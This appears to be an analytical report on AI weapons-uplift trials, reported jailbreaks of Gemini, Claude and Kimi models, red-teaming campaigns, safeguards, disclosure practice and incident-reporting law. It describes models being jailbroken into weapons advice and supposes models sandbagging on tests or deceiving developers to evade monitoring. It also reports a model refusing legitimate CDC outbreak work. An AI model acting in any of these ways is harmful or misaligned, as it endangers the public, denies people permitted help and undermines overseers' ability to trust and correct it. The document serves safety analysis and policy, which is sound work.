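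A fluent answer can mislead the person grading it as well as the person using it. Gupta and colleagues, most of them from Amazon, addressed this by using expert graders in a trial of an unreleased model. In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used AI. Technical graders generally needed weapons expertise or knowledge at or near PhD level in the relevant field. If graders disagreed too much, another expert joined them.

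The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model improved plans by at least a tenth of the grading scale, and by more than chance would explain, both for people who used it from the start and for people who used it to revise a plan. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters until it no longer exceeded the threshold. PhD scientists can therefore rate a model's answers highly even when those answers do not materially improve people's plans. However, the grades for the plans were predictions, since nobody carried the plans out.

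Newer models have not obviously changed this for beginners, but the evidence is thin. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a trial in which testers asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus with help from either an early version of Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi. The trial was too small to show whether one model helped more than the other.

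These trials largely leave out trained people. Kuhn and Palacios both worried more about experienced people than about amateurs, because someone with laboratory skills can recognise a model's mistakes and use the parts that are right. Indian police arrested a physician in August 2025 on suspicion of trying to extract the toxin ricin for an attack. An investigator told the newspaper that the suspect had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI said the information was already public, and Google said it didn't know enough to comment. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

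## The argument over safeguards and outside checks in 2026

### Aim Intelligence's later claims

In February 2026, less than three months after the Gemini test, Aim Intelligence said it had jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, in 30 minutes. Its announcement, published by CIO Influence as *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*, mentions detailed instructions for sarin and smallpox, and later anthrax. It omits the number of attempts, the product tested and who judged the answers. It also describes the weakness as "near-universal", a much larger claim than one bad answer, without giving the number of topics tried or the success rate.

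In the announcement, the company also gives its own short account in English of the Gemini 3 Pro test. It says the team neutralised the model's "filtering mechanisms" in under five minutes. Taken literally, that means the team defeated Google's filters as well as the refusal training, but writers of press releases often use such terms loosely. The company gives the title of the mocking slide deck as "Jailbroken Fool Gemini 3", where the press had "Excused Stupid Gemini 3", so translation probably explains some of the odd wording in the coverage. The account doesn't mention smallpox.

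Anthropic had not responded publicly by 23 February, according to Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* (2026). Intelligibberish is an anonymous website and a weak source, and it could not establish whether Aim Intelligence had told Anthropic before the announcement. Anthropic did publish a report that month, though not in reply to Aim Intelligence, conceding that people could misuse its model, as Google had conceded in its own documents. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the report, in which Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" when operating a computer, including knowingly giving small amounts of support to work towards chemical weapons.

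In September, Haon Park, Aim Intelligence's chief technology officer, told a conference the company had organised in Seoul that even the models with the best reputation for safety could be jailbroken or made to change their persona within ten minutes (김, 2026, *에임인텔리전스, 'AI 레드티밍·가드레일'로 안전한 AI 생태계 구축*, ZDNet Korea). The "or" makes this claim hard to interpret, since getting a chatbot to change its persona is usually far easier than getting weapons instructions from it. Park also said that finding weaknesses was not enough and that companies needed objective assessments based on international standards, but neither of Aim Intelligence's timed claims about weapons came with such an assessment.

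### New investors and a partnership with OpenAI

Samsung's venture capital arm led a funding round of about 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) for Aim Intelligence in 2026, around five times the total it had raised by the previous August. A month after that round closed, LG Electronics, Hyundai's ZER01NE Ventures and Naver's D2SF fund also invested, according to *"투자사가 고객"...에임인텔리전스, LG전자·네이버 D2SF서 투자 유치* (방, 2026). NAVER (2026) announced its investment on 9 June. Some of the investors are also customers. LG is developing security for robots and home devices with the company, while Hyundai's and Naver's funds are arranging product trials within their groups.

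In October, Aim Intelligence launched a service that combines its attack tool, Stinger, with OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak. The service looks for weaknesses in customers' applications, and Aim Intelligence's specialists review the results. *에임인텔리전스, 오픈AI와 사이버보안 협력 확대* (방, 2026) describes the company as a "Select Partner" in OpenAI's partner network.

Aim Intelligence's jailbreaks already advertised its products, and the two models it named in its timed claims belong to competitors of its new partner, OpenAI. LG and Naver also develop language models. Aim Intelligence may simply have tested the most prominent new releases, and large customers could try its tools before they invested. Their investment is a reasonable sign that the products are useful, but it isn't evidence about what Gemini 3 Pro wrote about smallpox, which the investors had no particular need to check.

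### Whether protection can keep up

Park argues that "traditional safety approaches aren't scaling with capability advances", and that leading models share the same weaknesses. Better documented tests support at least the second claim. Franco (2026), who heads an AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran an automated campaign against two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The campaign made hundreds of thousands of attempts, covering 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three other models then re-examined every apparent success. The models under attack resisted most attempts, but Franco concluded that even the best models tested remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Using AI judges is a sensible way to grade so many answers, though they are better at detecting that an answer breaks the rules than at determining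 whether a recipe would work.

The Next Web reports that Cisco researchers tested 15 models from five companies with biological questions, and that success rates ranged from 8% to 88%. It also reports that Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. If attempts are independent, a user has about a 53% chance of at least one success in nine attempts against the model with the 8% rate (1 − 0.92⁹), and will probably succeed on the first attempt against the model with the 88% rate.

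Every model can be broken, but that does not show that protection is falling behind. The UK AI Security Institute took minutes to break one model and hours to break another released six months later, which is the opposite of the trend Park describes. The argument is stronger if it considers consequences, because the risk from jailbreaks depends on how often they work multiplied by how much harm the answers enable. If a developer halves the success rate but its new model gives three times the uplift, the risk still rises by half. Protection could therefore improve every year while the risk kept rising. Whether that is happening depends mostly on uplift, where the laboratory evidence for novices is still weak.

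People who think robustness follows investment can point to the same Cisco figures, because a gap between 8% and 88% is hard to explain if all leading models are equally exposed. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* gives a starker example. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every field tested, and a public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged. A developer that wanted to fix this known weakness could at least have tested for it before release. Together with the wide gap between companies in FAR.AI's cost estimates, this is strong evidence that developers have considerable control over how hard their models are to jailbreak.

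Safeguards can also block legitimate work, however. The Next Web also reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused dangerous questions more often without refusing harmless ones more often, which suggests that developers can sometimes avoid this trade-off, but probably not always.

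A bigger problem for the investment argument is that an attacker can choose the model. Anthropic's spending doesn't stop someone who uses DeepSeek instead, provided the weaker model is capable enough for the purpose. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which also lets an attacker avoid the developer's filters and account monitoring. Good safeguards on the most capable models still help for the months that other developers need to catch up, but they can't protect the public indefinitely.

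The best argument for defences outside the model is that they can work regardless of which chatbot someone consulted. A company that screens DNA orders, for example, checks whether a customer is asking for genetic material from a dangerous organism and can refuse the order. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in this screening and in federal rules for risky research. Screening is especially important for smallpox, because only two laboratories in the world are authorised to hold the virus. It offers no protection against sarin or homemade explosives, which need controls on other materials.

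Gounder was responding to a report by Anthropic (2026) on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Gounder counts five biological cases and notes that Anthropic blocked the users though no law required it to. Anthropic says it also shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

The disagreement is partly about what safeguards are for. The tests have already shown that they fail if they have to stop every determined attacker. But if their purpose is to make attacks slow, expensive and visible, the difference between five minutes and seven hours matters, because a longer attack gives monitoring more to detect. Anthropic seems to plan on this basis. Its protections against chemical and biological misuse, as listed in a risk report from early 2026, include real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty and rapid response,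 which would be of little use if the company expected its filters to stop every attack.

### How Moonshot responded to a jailbreak report

Mindgard, a British security company, jailbroke two Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot in July 2026 and got advice from them on biological weapons. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later, then published its findings on 12 September. According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), Moonshot contacted Mindgard only after the BBC asked for comment. Moonshot then opened an internal review.

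Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026) reports that Moonshot told the BBC it welcomed outside input "as a key pillar for building better and safer AI". Moonshot also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. Both companies could be right. DeepSeek's model refused all direct requests but failed almost completely against jailbreaks, so a high refusal rate means little unless the developer says what kind of requests it tested.

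Mindgard published its findings 47 days after first emailing Moonshot. That is shorter than the 90 days Google's security researchers normally give other software companies, but it gave Moonshot time to respond. Mindgard withheld the key part of its method and acknowledged that its result did not prove anyone could make a weapon, according to 송 (2026), in *중국 문샷AI 키미, 탈옥에 뚫려 생물무기·암살법 내놨다…오픈웨이트라 막기 더 어렵다*. Moonshot had not said whether or when it would fix the models. A fix would not change copies that people had already downloaded.

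The case suggests that a private report may go unanswered and that press attention can prompt a reply. This also counts in Aim Intelligence's favour, since a company that expects to be ignored has a reason to go to a newspaper. But Mindgard published dates that let outsiders judge both sides' conduct without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### What Google says about Gemini 4

Google's current models are from the Gemini 4 family. In October 2026, Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) with Gemini 4 Argon, along with a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The safeguards in the report include model training, interventions while the model is answering, and account enforcement after launch. These are the same basic layers that protected Gemini 3 Pro. The report also covers "AI control", which generally means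 limiting the damage a model could do if it misbehaved on its own, and "trusted access", which gives selected users access that the public does not have.

Google assessed Argon against both critical and "tracked" capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had outside testers examine the risks and considered whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform. This matters more as models improve, because a model that hid its abilities would make every other result look safer than it should.

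Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. In one widely quoted result, indirect prompt injection succeeded in 0.0% of attempts. *"클로드·GPT-6도 제쳤다"…구글, 차세대 최강 AI '제미나이 4 카본' 공개* (마, 2026) presents this as complete resistance to hacking. The result is good for people whose AI agents read untrusted web pages, but it does not measure how the model responds to a user who asks for weapons instructions directly. The number of attempts also matters, because a test with no successes in 100 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 3%.

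Google also released Carbon more gradually than Gemini 3 Pro, which had gone into its search engine on the first day. Carbon first went through voluntary US government testing. Google then gave access to selected cybersecurity specialists and partners in a programme called Fairwind. General release followed on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Nearly two weeks of limited access gave Google a chance to fix weaknesses before millions of people could exploit them, though cybersecurity specialists may not have been looking for weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

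### Who could check such a claim now

In October 2025, Google opened a reward programme for flaws in its AI products, but it excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what a model says. Google asked people to report those through each product's feedback tools, arguing that such problems need long-term work across the whole model and don't suit rewards for individual reports. Aim Intelligence therefore could not have expected payment for its Gemini finding. It could still have reported the finding privately, and the lack of a reward is a weak excuse for a company that believed it had obtained workable smallpox instructions.

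California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident it lists involve actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, death or injury after the developer loses control of the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A jailbreak demonstration that hurts nobody does not fit any of the four.

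The remaining kind, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If Gemini 3 had hidden its behaviour from Google on its own initiative, as some retellings of Aim Intelligence's claims implied, Google might have had to report that under today's rules. An ordinary jailbreak would not count. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a jailbreak could still be evidence that a company had failed to do so.

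New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version passed in June 2025 counted critical failures of technical controls as incidents if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A well-documented universal jailbreak for biological weapons could have met that test. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's, so a harmless demonstration most likely falls outside it now.

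The European Union has broader powers. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer has not provided enough information to judge its compliance with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's independent scientific panel. The Commission does not have to wait for a serious incident, which the Act defines by consequences such as death, serious damage to health or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a demonstration alone would not qualify. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

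A credible jailbreak could therefore prompt an EU evaluation, although the Commission does not have to investigate a newspaper story. Aim Intelligence would improve its chances by giving the panel its transcripts, the number of attempts and an expert's assessment of the answers. The Commission would also need to run the evaluation soon after the test, because Google can change a model's filters at any time. If the jailbreak failed months later, that would be weak evidence against the original claim.

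Unlike a journalist, an outside auditor with access to Google's records could find the test in the logs and read the model's answers, provided Google had kept the logs and Aim Intelligence identified its account.

Government institutes could test the claim directly. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a published example of British and American testers examining a new model together, though it covered hacking abilities rather than answers about weapons. The UK institute has no duty to examine a company's claim, but it could compare a confidential transcript with the same model's answers when its safeguards are off.
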